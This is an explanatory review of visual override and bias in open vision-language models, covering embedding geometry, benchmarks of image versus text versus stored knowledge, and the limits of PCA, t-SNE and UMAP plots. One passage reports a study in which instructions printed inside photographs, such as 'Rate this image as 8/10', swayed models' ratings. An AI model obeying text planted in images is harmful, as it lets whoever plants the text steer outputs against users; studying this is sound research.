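# Embedding projections and visual bias in open vision-language models

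## Images, text and stored knowledge in an open vision-language model

A vision-language model (VLM) is a neural network that takes images and text as input. Most recent VLMs reply in text. Given a photograph and a question, the model writes an answer one word, or piece of a word, at a time. That answer can draw on the picture, the wording of the prompt, and stored knowledge, which is what the model learned in training and can state from text alone. These sources usually agree. To see what happens when they conflict, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *When Seeing Overrides Knowing*, gave two models the words "The wolf is howling at the" and looked at the most likely next word. From the text alone, it was "moon". When they added a picture of a wolf howling at the sun, one of several hundred implausible scenes in their dataset, "sun" became more likely than "moon" in both models.

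The models' weights, the numbers set by training, were the same in both runs, so the association between wolves and the moon remained, but the picture outweighed it. This is called visual override. One proposed explanation is that the model turns pictures and words into vectors in the same space, and where the two kinds overlap, one can stand in for the other or distort it. Whether that is true depends on how the model processes a picture.

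### Vectors and how to compare them

A vector is an ordered list of numbers, and inside a VLM the list usually runs to several thousand. An embedding is a vector that stands for something, such as a word, a caption or a patch of an image. The dot product of two vectors a and b multiplies them entry by entry and adds up the results:

a · b = a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ

It grows when the vectors point the same way, and also when either one gets longer. Cosine similarity removes the second effect by dividing by both lengths:

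cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Cosine similarity runs from 1 (same direction) through 0 (at right angles) to −1 (opposite). The vectors (3, 4) and (6, 8) have a dot product of 50 and a cosine similarity of 1, while both measures are 0 for (3, 4) and (4, −3). Neo, Ong and colleagues (2024) note in *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* that vectors for image patches tend to be much longer than vectors for words. A large dot product between the two may therefore mostly reflect length, which cosine similarity ignores.

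If k is a vector of length 1, a · k measures how far the vector a extends along the direction of k. Projecting a onto a few such directions, all at right angles to one another, keeps its components along them and drops the rest. The literature also uses "projection" for the small network that passes image vectors to a language model, but "connector" is a less ambiguous name for that network.

### From pixels to a word

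LLaVA 1.5 is an open model that interpretability researchers often study. It is a decoder-based VLM, which means it feeds image vectors into a language model that writes the answer. As Neo and colleagues describe, software first crops the image to a square, resizes it and cuts it into a 24 by 24 grid of 576 patches. A vision encoder then turns each patch into a vector. Inside the encoder, each patch can draw on information from every other patch, so the vector for a patch of sky may contain information about a wolf below it. However, Neo and colleagues found that information about an object sits mostly in the vectors at the object's own location.

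The connector then converts these vectors into a form that the language model accepts. In the first LLaVA, which *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023) introduced, the connector was a single matrix W. It multiplied the encoder's output Z to give H = WZ, with each vector in H the same size as a word embedding. LLaVA 1.5 instead uses a small multi-layer network, which outputs 576 image tokens. Although image tokens are the same size as word embeddings, Neo and colleagues point out that they have no sensible reading in the model's vocabulary.

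Converting text to vectors takes fewer steps. A tokenizer splits the prompt into pieces, and a lookup table supplies a vector for each. The model then joins the two sequences, putting the image tokens before the text tokens. *PaliGemma* (2024), a paper on an open model from Google, describes the same arrangement. The same layers then process both kinds of token.

The hidden state is the vector that the model holds for one token after a given layer. Each layer adds two things to it:

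h(i, l) = h(i, l−1) + a(i, l) + f(i, l)

Here h(i, l) is the hidden state of token i after layer l, a is the output of attention, and f is the output of a feed-forward network, which many papers call the MLP. The feed-forward network processes each token separately, so information from the image can reach the text tokens only through attention.

Attention works in parallel units called heads. Of the two models in the wolf test, LLaVA-NeXT-7B has 32 layers with 32 heads each, and Gemma3-12B has 48 layers with 16 heads each. A head multiplies each hidden state by three learned matrices to get a query q, a key k and a value v. For token i, it computes the dot product of qᵢ with the key kⱼ of every token j that token i can attend to, and divides by √d, where d is the number of entries in a key. The softmax function turns these scores into positive weights that add up to 1, so tokens whose keys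 line up better with the query get larger weights. The head's output for token i is the weighted sum of the values vⱼ.

In LLaVA, each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. When the image comes before the question, the question tokens can therefore draw on the image, but the question cannot affect the image tokens at any layer. Text placed before the image can affect them, and *Linguistic Context Recodes Visual Representations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which such prefixes changed the image representations. Studies that measure image tokens in a VLM therefore need to report the text that preceded them.

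At the end, the model computes the dot product of the last token's hidden state (in the wolf sentence, the second "the") with one learned vector for each entry in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits, and softmax turns them into probabilities. The picture can affect these probabilities only through that final hidden state. "Sun" gets a higher probability than "moon" when the hidden state has a larger dot product with the vector for "sun", which means it lies far enough along the direction from "moon" to "sun".

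The case for a shared space also begins with attention. In *When Language Overwrites Vision*, Saini, Tang and colleagues (2026) argue that a dot product between a text query and an image key is meaningful only if both use the same coordinates, so a decoder-based VLM must align images with text to some degree. This seems right, but the requirement is weaker than it sounds, because queries and keys are hidden states multiplied by learned matrices, and those matrices can line up two vectors that started far apart. Attention could in principle work well with image tokens and text tokens in separate regions.

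Other open models pass images to the language model in different ways. *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that Gemma 3 divides an image of 896 by 896 pixels into 4,096 patches, then averages neighbouring patch vectors to produce 256 image tokens before a linear connector. Qwen3-VL merges each block of two by two patch vectors into one image token. According to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), it also takes features from three intermediate levels of the vision encoder and adds them to the hidden states of the first three language-model layers, a design that goes back to the DeepStack model.

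When image information enters a model at several points, a measurement taken at the first one can miss the information that matters. Du, Nian and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models*, tested this by recolouring one object in a photograph from red to blue and sending the edited version through only some of the entry points. In the original DeepStack model, the edit changed 63% of answers about the object when sent through the later entry points and 5% when sent through the first. The pattern was reversed in two sizes of Qwen3-VL, where the edit changed 65–74% of answers when sent through the first entry point and none when sent through the later ones.

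A few recent models have no vision encoder. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4 that projects raw image patches directly into the language model's space, and *Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders* (2026) describes a second open model of this type, Inkling from Thinking Machines Lab. In *What Does the Visual Encoder Buy?*, Ge, Li and Qiu (2026) trained small models with and without a pretrained encoder and compared how well they predicted text that accompanied an image. The encoder gave an advantage when the image was intact, especially in reading text inside pictures, but when the image patches were shuffled, the two kinds of model did about equally well on five of six image types. Ge and colleagues also found that large public encoder-free models, including Gemma 4 12B, acquire much of this ability in training. Nearly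 all the work on overlap concerns models with an encoder, and its findings may not carry over to models without one.

### Models in which image and text meet only once

LLaVA's image encoder comes from CLIP, a different kind of VLM called a dual-encoder model. One encoder handles images, the other handles text, and each produces a single vector for its whole input. Training raises the cosine similarity of matching images and captions and lowers it for mismatched pairs. To classify the wolf picture, one would encode "a wolf howling at the moon" and "a wolf howling at the sun" and pick the caption with the higher cosine similarity to the image.

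That number is the only link between the image and the text in a dual-encoder model. Words do not attend to image patches, and the model generates no text, so it has no partial sentence to complete from stored knowledge. It can match an image to the wrong caption, but it cannot override "moon" with "sun" as LLaVA-NeXT does.

Results from dual encoders such as CLIP can settle only some questions about LLaVA. Much of the geometric literature starts from CLIP and its modality gap, the separation of image vectors and text vectors into different regions. LLaVA does not use CLIP's text encoder. It takes the patch vectors from the end of the image encoder, rather than the one summary vector that CLIP's training compares with captions, and sends them through a connector and dozens of further layers. However, the image encoder learned from captions, so language has shaped the image vectors before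 the language model receives them. The same is true of Gemma 3, whose encoder, SigLIP, learned under a variation of CLIP's objective, according to the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025).

### Four things called visual bias

In the wolf example, the image prevailed over stored knowledge. Whether that is a fault depends on the question, since a person looking at the picture might well finish the sentence with "sun" too. In *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026) used a less ambiguous question. They showed five open models everyday objects in the wrong colour, such as a blue strawberry, and asked what colour the object usually is. The models answered correctly more than 90% of the time when the object was its normal colour, but only 17.7% to 55.7% of the time when it was recoloured, because they often reported the colour in the picture.

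An image can also contradict the prompt. Suppose a caption mentions a dog, the photograph shows a cat, and the model answers "cat". This is also visual override, but the image has overridden text in the prompt rather than stored knowledge. The word "dog" has its own tokens and hidden states, which a researcher can find and edit, whereas the usual colour of strawberries is stored in the weights and isn't represented at any token position until some layer retrieves it. The mechanism that determines the model's answer in one case may not do so in the other.

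People often discuss the reverse, language override, under the same name, even though in this case the answer doesn't reflect the picture. *Cross-Modal Taxonomic Generalization in (Vision-) Language Models* (2026) mentions a model that predicts four legs when shown a dog with three. Saini and colleagues collected photographs that contain a dining table but no person, cup or bottle, and found that models frequently report the missing items, which tend to appear near "dining table" in text. Since both kinds of override occur in open models, sometimes within the same family, an explanation that predicts only one of them is incomplete.

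The last sense is social. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *A Stereotype Content Analysis on Color-related Social Bias*, generated pictures of the same person in the same scene in white, red or blue, asked eight open models to "describe this person objectively", and scored the descriptions for warmth and competence. Colour affected the scores. Kolli, Cavelius and colleagues (2026), in *StylisticBias*, changed one feature at a time on 500 synthetic faces and had six open models choose between pairs such as "wealthy" and "poor". About 15 visual attributes accounted for nearly 80% of the total shift, with clothing style the strongest. This kind of bias doesn't require one source of information to override another, since the model may see a red shirt correctly and still be biased by what it associates with red shirts. Choi and colleagues used an embedding projection, but they applied it to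 the text of the descriptions, so their scores don't measure where image tokens lie inside the model.

### The overlap explanation as a claim that could fail

Saini and colleagues give the most direct version of the geometric explanation, which they apply to language override. They argue that training pushes image tokens too far towards the directions along which text vectors vary most. Statistical patterns in language then crowd out visual detail, and the model reports a cup on a table because one is usually there. A similar explanation would fit the wolf, since an image token close enough to the vectors for "sun" might have the same effect as the written word.

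There are two separate claims here: that image and text representations share a region or a set of directions, and that this sharing causes the override.

Two sets of vectors can share directions without occupying the same region. If one swarm of points sits near the floor of a room and another near the ceiling, and both stretch from north to south, they overlap by a measure of common directions but not by a measure of distance. Evidence for the first claim therefore needs a stated measure and layer, and a comparison with unrelated vectors. *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* (2026), for example, reports that in Gemma, images and words for the same concept align from the first layer, although nobody trained the model to align them. If that holds, it supports the first claim but doesn't affect the second.

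Overlap might be present whenever a VLM processes an image, even when it answers correctly, and it might be what lets the model name what is in the image. To support the second claim, a researcher has to change the overlap, leave as much else as possible alone, and find that the answer moves from one source to the other. The researcher also has to check that an equally large change in unrelated directions doesn't have the same effect, because almost any large enough disturbance will alter some answers.

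A further difficulty, perhaps the most serious, is that cosine similarity is symmetric, so a high value between the image and text vectors does not indicate which will prevail. An overlap explanation needs another factor that favours one of them, and that factor might explain the outcome by itself. Ortu and colleagues and Lietzow and colleagues both trace the outcome to a small set of attention heads, which could favour one source whatever the geometry.

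This research requires open models, whose weights anyone can download. A company that sells access to a closed model typically returns only text and perhaps some probabilities. Researchers can still show such a model a blue strawberry and count its answers, but they can't compute the angle between an image token and a word at layer 15, or alter the token and run the remaining layers again. Lietzow and colleagues used NNsight, a software library that reads and overwrites a model's internal values while it runs, which requires the model itself. The models in their study have between 3 and 10 billion parameters, and the larger of the two in the wolf test has 12 billion. Some open VLMs are now much larger, such as the largest Qwen3-VL, which has 235 billion. In both the Qwen and PaliGemma families, the bigger model was less swayed by the blue strawberry, so results at this scale may not hold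 for the largest systems.

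## Behavioural tests of which source wins

Any explanation of override has to predict which source will win in a given case. Most of the evidence comes from tests that measure only the model's answers. Researchers create a conflict between the sources, ask a question, and count how often the answer matches each source. Some of the best-known results come from closed models.

### When stored knowledge or text beats the image

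*Vision Language Models are Biased* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can count correctly when one detail of something familiar has been changed. Its test set, VLMBias, includes 23 birds with three legs and 68 mammals with five, along with altered logos, flags, chess positions and game boards. The questions are neutral, such as "How many legs does this animal have?" Earlier tests often put a false claim in the question, so it was unclear whether the picture or the wording had misled the model.

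Five closed models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, made no mistakes on the unaltered pictures. On the altered ones, their average accuracy was 17.05%, and for three-legged birds it was 1.01%. 75.70% of answers matched the one Vo and colleagues had predicted from common knowledge, such as two legs for a bird. If the models were simply bad at counting, their wrong answers would be spread over many numbers.

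The picture seems to help trigger the error. Accuracy rose by 21.09 points when Vo and colleagues masked the background, and fell by 2 to 6 points when they wrote the subject's name on the picture. Plausibly, the model recognises a chicken and "chicken" brings up "two legs", in which case this kind of language override would start with visual information.

In one part of VLMBias, Vo and colleagues drew grids in which the number of dots or tally marks per cell followed a regular pattern, then changed one cell. Models often gave the number that the pattern implied for that cell. The grids were new, so the expected answer must have come from the rest of the image rather than from stored facts. Some errors that seem to come from stored knowledge overriding the image may therefore reflect a broader tendency to report what is expected. An explanation based on text directions does not obviously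 account for that tendency.

In an early version of *Vision Language Models are Biased*, telling models to double-check, or to rely only on the image, raised counting accuracy by only about 2 points. On a subset of the questions, accuracy rose with reasoning length to about 40%, then fell, though harder questions may have prompted longer reasoning. Worked examples might help more than instructions. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) compares leg counts with counts of circles and abstract shapes, which have no usual number. If a few examples in the prompt correct the leg count, the model could probably count already.

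Somewhat newer models have the same weakness. *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026) introduces another set of altered pictures, PriVE-Bench, and separates errors that match prior expectations from other errors. On its counting questions, GPT-5 was right 15.1% of the time and gave the answer that matched prior expectations 84.5% of the time. Among the open models, Qwen3-VL-8B was right 14.8% of the time, Qwen3-VL-32B 13.0% and Gemma-3-12B 36.8%. On questions about whether something is present, the larger Qwen model scored 74.4% and the smaller 31.9%, so size helped with these questions but not with counting. GPT-5 dates from 2025, and these figures may not hold for the strongest models of late 2026.

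In these tests the image competes with stored knowledge. Deng, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Words or Vision*, set it against text in the prompt. For each image and question, GPT-4o wrote one description that supported the right answer and another that supported a wrong one. A third condition used an unrelated Wikipedia passage. A sentence in the prompt warned that the text might contain errors. Deng and colleagues then calculated a text preference ratio for ten models:

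TPR = p_text / (p_text + p_image)

Here p_text is the share of answers that match the model's answer from the text alone, and p_image is the share that match its answer from the image alone. The calculation excludes questions where those two answers agree.

LLaVA-NeXT-7B's accuracy dropped from 79.45% to 28.69% when everyday photographs were paired with wrong descriptions, and its text preference ratio was 85.52%. The ratio was 67.56% for the 34-billion-parameter version and only 9.58% for Claude Sonnet, which lost no accuracy. Deng and colleagues call the tendency to favour text over the image "blind faith in text" and find it stronger in open models.

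The name is too broad for some of their results. Qwen2-VL-7B's ratio was 2.99% for identifying the brand behind a website, 29.22% on everyday photographs and 70.23% on mathematical problems with pictures. On the photographs, its accuracy still fell from 85.51% to 50.79%, which suggests that many of its answers matched neither source. A drop in accuracy can therefore overstate how often a model followed the text.

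Text had more influence when it came before the image. Deng and colleagues suggest that the models inherit a preference for certain positions from language models. Alternatively, the earlier text may have changed the image tokens. Both explanations would produce the same answers.

### When models can't ignore the image

In the watermelon test, the correct answer comes from stored knowledge. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing or Knowing?*, showed a model a watermelon with a red rind, told it to ignore the image, and asked for the colour of a watermelon's outer shell. It answered "red". When told to consider only the image, the same model said that a horse shown with an abnormal number of legs had the usual four.

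Both examples illustrate WhatIfVis, a benchmark of 3,049 pictures that contradict common knowledge, such as the Eiffel Tower in a desert or a pencil that outweighs a basketball. Li and colleagues tested two sizes each of three open models, Qwen2.5-VL, Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4. They asked every question twice, once telling the model to use the image and once telling it to ignore the image. A model scored only if it gave the higher probability to the image's answer in the first case and to the usual answer in the second.

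Random choices would score 25% on this measure, and a model that always followed the same source would score zero. The average was 14.7%. The models evidently tended to stick with one source whatever the instruction, but which source depended on the type of question. They leaned towards the image for colour and size, and towards stored knowledge for counts, weights and an object's surroundings or characteristics. Average scores ranged from 32.8% on colour to 2.8% on counts and 0.5% on weights, though the score for weights is based on only 67 pictures.

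Li and colleagues suggest that models use the image when they can read the answer directly from the pixels and neglect it when the answer requires further inference. Colour, counts and weights fit this explanation, but size and surroundings do not, so something else must be involved. Models leaned towards the image for size, which Li and colleagues classify as needing inference, and towards stored knowledge for surroundings, which are directly visible.

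Their colour result agrees with the blue-strawberry test by Lietzow and colleagues. It is harder to reconcile with *Can Vision-Language Models Truly Understand Images?* (2026), which reports that most models score only around 30% on questions about object colour in a benchmark designed to go beyond common sense. But accuracy doesn't show whether the wrong answers were the objects' usual colours, and the models may have had trouble with the pictures for other reasons.

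Each WhatIfVis picture has a matching sentence that states the same false fact. When told to use the evidence, models followed the sentence 73.9% of the time and the picture 45.7% of the time. When told to ignore it, they succeeded at almost the same rate for both (69.5% and 68.9%). So the watermelon error is real, but the models found pictures no harder to ignore than sentences. They were worse at using pictures when asked to. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favours text, because the sentence gives the answer outright.

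Shalankin (2026), in *Don't Look at the Numbers*, printed instructions such as "Rate this image as 8/10" on 700 street photographs from 14 cities, using even numbers from 0 to 10. Six open models then rated each photograph's visual appeal from 0 to 10. The printed number accounted for 18% of the variance in scores from Gemma-4-E4B, the least affected model, and 77% in those from Qwen3-VL-8B. When asked for a score without reasoning first, Qwen3-VL-8B returned the printed number whenever that number was 2, 4, 6 or 8. Reasoning first did not remove the effect.

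Shalankin reports that printed numbers had 2.5 times the effect of severe image degradation. That figure comes from one model, Qwen3-VL-4B, whose scores moved by an average of 2.09 points in response to printed numbers and 0.85 points in response to blur or compression. The second average appears to combine mild and severe damage. The heaviest blur alone, which made the photographs almost unrecognisable, lowered scores by 2.15 points, so printed numbers had about as much effect as the most severe damage in the test.

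This is an unusual case of visual override because writing in the image prevails over the rest of the image. The writing is also an instruction, and a model might obey it without seeing the street any differently. Obedience can't fully explain the effect, though, because Shalankin also tested two statements in three models, "Score: 8/10" and "Another person rated this 8/10", with various numbers, and both shifted scores. A bare "8/10" had no significant effect on Gemma-4-E4B.

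Shalankin then trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers or regressions, on the hidden states of five of the models. At each layer, one probe predicted the printed number and another predicted the score that the model gave the clean photograph. Accuracy on the number first reached about 94% or more between layers 4 and 12. In four models it levelled off by layer 14, and predictions of the score were best later, at layers 16 to 29. Shalankin describes this order as common to all five models, but in Gemma-3-4b both probes performed best at layer 34. The order is also only a correlation, because a probe can detect the number at layer 12 even if the number affects the score elsewhere.

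Shalankin also computed the cosine similarity between the hidden states for a photograph with and without the printed number. In both Gemma models it was above 0.95 by the second layer, yet the numbers still changed the models' scores. In Qwen3-VL-4B, similarity dropped from 0.87 at layer 6 to 0.099 at layer 7, where the probe could first identify the number reliably, and later recovered to 0.851. The measure compares two versions of one image and does not measure overlap between image and text vectors, although Shalankin calls a similarity above 0.95 "fusion" of text and vision. The Gemma results do show that two hidden states can be almost parallel and still lead to different answers.

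### Clearer evidence or heavier weight?

Which source wins can also depend on how a prompt identifies its subject. *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress* (2026) studies prompts that contradict a model's stored knowledge about a person or thing. Models relied on stored knowledge more often when a picture identified the subject than when the text named it.

Pezeshkpour, Aminnaseri and Hruschka found in *Mixed Signals* (2025) that models shifted towards the image as the text of the question grew more complex. Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026), who cite this result in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, point out that the text may have become weaker evidence, or the models may have given text less weight.

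Separating them requires controlling the quality of both sources. *The Illusion of Grounding* (2026) notes that standard hallucination tests, such as POPE, do not vary text, image quality and conflict on the same items. Barua and colleagues did something close to this with 2,765 questions. One question is about the colour of the sky, which the passage describes as grey and the photograph shows as blue. They blurred the image in steps, replaced a growing share of the words in the passage, and tested four open models on every combination of blur and word replacement.

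They measured preference as log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the text answer's probability to the image answer's probability. Zero means that both answers are equally likely, and a positive value means that the text's answer is more likely. They recorded the log-odds with the question alone (π₀), with the text added (s_T), with the image added (s_V) and with both added (s_J). The strength of each source's evidence is the change in log-odds when that source is added to the question, which is e_T = s_T − π₀ for the text and e_V = s_V − π₀ for the image.

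If the model treats text and image as independent witnesses, Bayes' rule says that their log-odds should add up. Barua and colleagues allow each source its own weight:

s_J = β_T e_T + β_V e_V + π₀

An unbiased observer would have both weights equal to 1. The ratio β_T / β_V measures a quantity called integration bias, and a value below 1 means the model gives more weight to the image.

Suppose a model has no initial preference between "grey" and "blue", so π₀ = 0. The passage is clear, with e_T = 3, so from the text alone the model would choose "grey" with a probability of 95%. The photograph is less clear, with e_V = −1, so from the image alone it would choose "blue" with a probability of 73%. Let the model favour vision, with β_T = 0.6 and β_V = 1. Then:

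s_J = 0.6 × 3 + 1 × (−1) + 0 = 0.8

This converts to a 69% probability of "grey". The model follows the text even though it gives the image more weight. If the passage were only as clear as the photograph (e_T = 1), the result would be −0.4 and the model would choose "blue" with 60% probability.

To test the formula, Barua and colleagues fitted the weights to cases in which at most one source was damaged, then predicted the cases in which both were. The predictions accounted for 80–86% of the variance in three models and 69% in Gemma3-4B. A rule in which the model follows whichever source makes it more certain did much worse. The weights also worked without refitting when black patches replaced the blur and less relevant passages replaced the scrambled ones.

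The ranges below cover three question sets, on documents, everyday photographs and real-world scenes. The first ratio compares average evidence strength in undamaged inputs.

| Model | Text evidence ÷ image evidence | Text weight ÷ image weight |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 1.36–2.66 | 1.06–1.45 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 1.44–2.88 | 0.56–0.68 |
| Gemma3-4B | 1.41–3.77 | 0.96–1.27 |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 1.86–3.07 | 0.56–0.65 |

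Text was the stronger evidence in every case, as expected when a passage states the answer and the image needs interpretation. Qwen3.5-4B gave images more weight throughout. It leaned towards the image on documents, where the two sources were closest in strength, and towards the text on real-world scenes, where the text's advantage was greatest.

This means that much of the "blind faith" in text that Deng and colleagues reported may be a reasonable response to unusually clear text. GPT-4o wrote the wrong descriptions in that study specifically to answer the question, and Barua and colleagues reused passages from it for two of their three sets. Some bias remains, since Qwen2.5-VL-3B also gave text extra weight, but the two more recent models in the table, Qwen3.5-4B and GLM-4.6V-Flash, did the reverse.

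The formula has not yet been tested on the howling wolf or watermelon examples. Barua and colleagues varied the text and the image but did not deliberately vary stored knowledge, which would enter through π₀, the model's initial preference. One result already hints at a problem with this term. Bayes' rule requires π₀ to have a weight of 1, but when they let the weight vary, it came out close to 1 for three models and only 0.53 to 0.66 for Qwen3.5-4B.

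### Where the choice happens

A wrong answer that looks like language bias may have a visual cause. *When Visual Signals Mislead* (2026) asks whether an object has an attribute that it lacks, once with the real image and once with a blank grey one. If language bias caused the false "yes", how strongly the model leans towards "yes" with the blank image should predict the error. Its leaning with the real image predicted individual errors better. The comparison somewhat favours the real image, because the answer itself comes from that run, but it shows why researchers can't tell from the answer alone which source produced it.

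Multiple-choice tests have a related problem. *Seeing is Believing* (2026) requires each question to have one option that matches the picture and three that fit common sense. This stops models from finding the answer by eliminating absurd options, but a model guessing at random would pick a common-sense answer three times out of four.

The formula from Barua and colleagues helps separate two versions of the overlap explanation. If image tokens lie too close to common text directions and lose detail, the visual evidence e_V should be weak even when the prompt contains no passage. If the passage itself distorts the image tokens, the image's influence should depend on what the passage contains. Barua and colleagues tested for this dependence by adding an interaction term, e_T × e_V, which improved the fit by at most 0.001. This counts against the second version, though a distortion of constant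 size could still lower β_V.

Neither e_V nor β_V corresponds to a particular layer. A model can report four legs on a five-legged horse either because its vision encoder lost the information about the fifth leg or because that information reached the language model but had no effect on the final hidden state.

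## Plots and distances that compare image and text embeddings

Researchers have to examine a model's vectors to tell whether it lost a piece of visual information or failed to use it. They usually start with a scatter plot. An embedding from CLIP, the dual-encoder model that supplies LLaVA's image encoder, often has 512 entries, but a plot has two axes, so the plotting method discards most of the information. Whether images and text appear to overlap depends heavily on what it discards.

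### Four vectors, two opposite answers

Imagine a dual-encoder model whose embeddings have only three entries:

| | Image | Text |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | (3, 1, 0) | (−3, 1, 0) |
| Dog | (3, 0, 1) | (−3, 0, 1) |

The first entry of each embedding depends only on whether the input is an image or text, and the other two depend only on the animal. The cosine similarity between the cat image and the word "cat" is −0.8, so their embeddings point in nearly opposite directions. The similarity between the cat image and the dog image is 0.9. By this measure, images and text don't overlap at all. The model can still label the cat image correctly because the image is more similar to "cat" (−0.8) than to "dog" (−0.9).

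Subtracting the mean image vector (3, ½, ½) from both images and the mean text vector (−3, ½, ½) from both words moves the cat image and the word "cat" to (0, ½, −½), and both dog vectors to (0, −½, ½). Each image then coincides with its word, whereas before the subtraction the images and words were completely separate.

### Principal component analysis

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. It has four steps:

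1. Average all n vectors, images and text together, and subtract that average m from each.
2. Compute the covariance matrix C = (1/n) Σ (xᵢ − m)(xᵢ − m)ᵀ, which records how much each entry varies and which entries vary together.
3. Find the eigenvectors of C, the directions that C stretches without turning. They lie at right angles to one another, and the eigenvalue of each is the variance along it.
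4. Keep the two eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues and project every vector onto them. The two results are its coordinates on the plot.

In the four-vector example, the first principal component is the direction (1, 0, 0), which accounts for 94.7% of the variance. The second is (0, 1, −1)/√2, which accounts for the other 5.3%. On the plot, the images are at 3 on the horizontal axis and the words at −3, while the cat vectors are at 0.71 on the vertical axis and the dog vectors at −0.71. The plot therefore shows an image cluster and a text cluster. If the first component were removed, each image would coincide exactly with its word.

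The result of PCA also depends on which vectors are included. PCA on the two words alone finds only the direction from dog to cat, because both vectors have −3 as their first entry. The image vectors vary along the same direction, even though they are far from the word vectors.

If a straight line separates images from text on a PCA plot, a flat boundary also separates them in the full space, because each plot coordinate is a weighted sum of the original entries. However, two groups that overlap on the plot may be far apart along a component that it leaves out. *LiteEmbed* (2026) gives an example from CLIP's text embeddings. The first component separates broad categories, such as a British Shorthair cat from an SUV, but the fourth better separates two cat breeds, Maine Coon and Bengal, so a plot of the first two components would not show the difference between the breeds.

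### t-SNE and UMAP

PCA keeps large-scale differences, while t-SNE and UMAP are designed to keep each point next to its nearest neighbours, which distorts distances.

t-SNE first turns distances into probabilities. If dᵢⱼ is the distance between vectors i and j in the full space, then:

p(j|i) = exp(−dᵢⱼ² / 2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−dᵢₖ² / 2σᵢ²)

The sum runs over every point other than i. A setting called perplexity, roughly the number of neighbours that count, fixes the width σᵢ for each point. t-SNE then averages p(j|i) and p(i|j), divides by the number of points to get Pᵢⱼ, and places dots on the page. Each pair of dots gets a value Qᵢⱼ proportional to 1 / (1 + squared distance on the page). t-SNE moves the dots step by step to reduce the mismatch Σ Pᵢⱼ log(Pᵢⱼ / Qᵢⱼ), until no small move reduces it further.

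UMAP starts from a graph that links each point to its nearest neighbours, with stronger links for closer pairs. It then arranges the dots by pulling linked pairs together and pushing others apart. With either method, the axes have no meaning, and the gap between two clusters does not measure how far apart they are in the original embedding space.

*t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) shows how badly a t-SNE plot can mislead. Adding the same constant c to every squared distance multiplies the numerator of p(j|i) and every term of its denominator by exp(−c / 2σᵢ²), which cancels. The probabilities don't change, so t-SNE can produce the same set of plots as before.

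Suppose points in the same cluster are 1 apart and points in different clusters are 3 apart, so the squared distances are 1 and 9. Adding 100 makes them 101 and 109, and the distances become 10.05 and 10.44. The clusters have nearly vanished, but t-SNE can draw the same picture. The silhouette score does register the change. For each point it is

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

where a is the average distance to the rest of the point's own cluster and b is the average distance to the nearest other cluster. Here it falls from 0.67 to 0.04.

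Bergam and colleagues took measurements of gene activity in 2,638 cells and built a weakly clustered dataset whose t-SNE plot was almost indistinguishable from that of the original data. In another test, they took 200 points that were all equally far apart, changed the distances very slightly, and got strikingly different plots. This sensitivity is a particular concern with embeddings, because distances between high-dimensional vectors are often nearly equal.

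t-SNE can also hide clusters. Adding one point at the centre of two clear clusters was enough to break up the plot in a test by Bergam and colleagues. *T-SNE Is Not Optimized to Reveal Clusters in Data* (2021) collects datasets with clear clusters that t-SNE fails to show, and tuning the perplexity did not solve the problem. The proofs by Bergam and colleagues do not cover UMAP, but they cite work by Chari and Pachter, who found that both methods distort distances heavily and often misrepresent neighbours and clusters in genetic data.

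CLIP does separate image and text embeddings. *Reevaluating the Intra-Modal Misalignment Hypothesis in CLIP* (2026) plots the same embeddings with UMAP, PCA and t-SNE, and images and text are clearly apart. The PCA plot is the strongest evidence of the three because PCA can hide a separation but can't create one. The t-SNE and UMAP plots don't show how wide the gap is, or whether a change to the model has narrowed it.

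### Measurements to report with a plot

The simplest measure is the distance between the mean image vector and the mean text vector, after scaling every embedding to length 1. It can range from 0 to 2. It ignores which image belongs with which caption, and it doesn't take into account how spread out each group is. Schrodi, Hoffmann and colleagues (2024), in *Two Effects, One Trigger*, propose a relative modality gap to deal with both problems:

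RMG = D_pair / (D_within + D_pair)

D_pair is the average distance between matching images and captions, and D_within is the average distance between members of the same group. Both use cosine similarity, rescaled so that 0 means the same direction and 1 means opposite directions.

Two groups of embeddings can have the same mean but different shapes. *Multimodal Representation Alignment for Cross-modal Information Retrieval* (Xu and Leiva, 2025) therefore adds the Wasserstein distance, which measures the least total movement needed to turn one group of points into the other.

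Linear separability is how well a flat boundary divides images from text. Testing it requires vectors that were not used to choose the boundary, because a linear classifier can perfectly divide almost any 513 vectors of 512 entries each, however they are labeled. An alternative is to pick one direction and compute the AUC, the probability that a random image lies further along it than a random text. An AUC of 1 means complete separation and 0.5 means none. In *One Geometry, Different Outcomes*, Sharma and Saxena (2026) computed this AUC for CLIP and SigLIP models on held-out data. It was 1.0 along the first principal component, between 0.437 and 0.781 along the second, and 0.5 on average along random directions.

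Nearest neighbours can answer two different questions. One is whether an embedding's closest neighbour comes from its own group, which measures separation. In the four-vector example, these measures all change completely when the means go:

| Measure | Original vectors | After subtracting group means |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between means, at length 1 | 1.90 | 0 |
| Relative modality gap | 0.95 | 0 |
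| Best possible linear accuracy | 100% | 50% |
| Nearest neighbour in the same group | 100% | 0% |

Nearest-neighbour overlap measures how similarly images and texts are arranged. If the word "cat" lies near "dog" and far from "truck", for example, a matching arrangement would place pictures of cats near pictures of dogs and far from pictures of trucks. The measure takes each item's closest few neighbours among the images and among the texts, and counts how many appear in both lists. A gap between the image and text embeddings does not affect it, because it never compares an image with a text directly.

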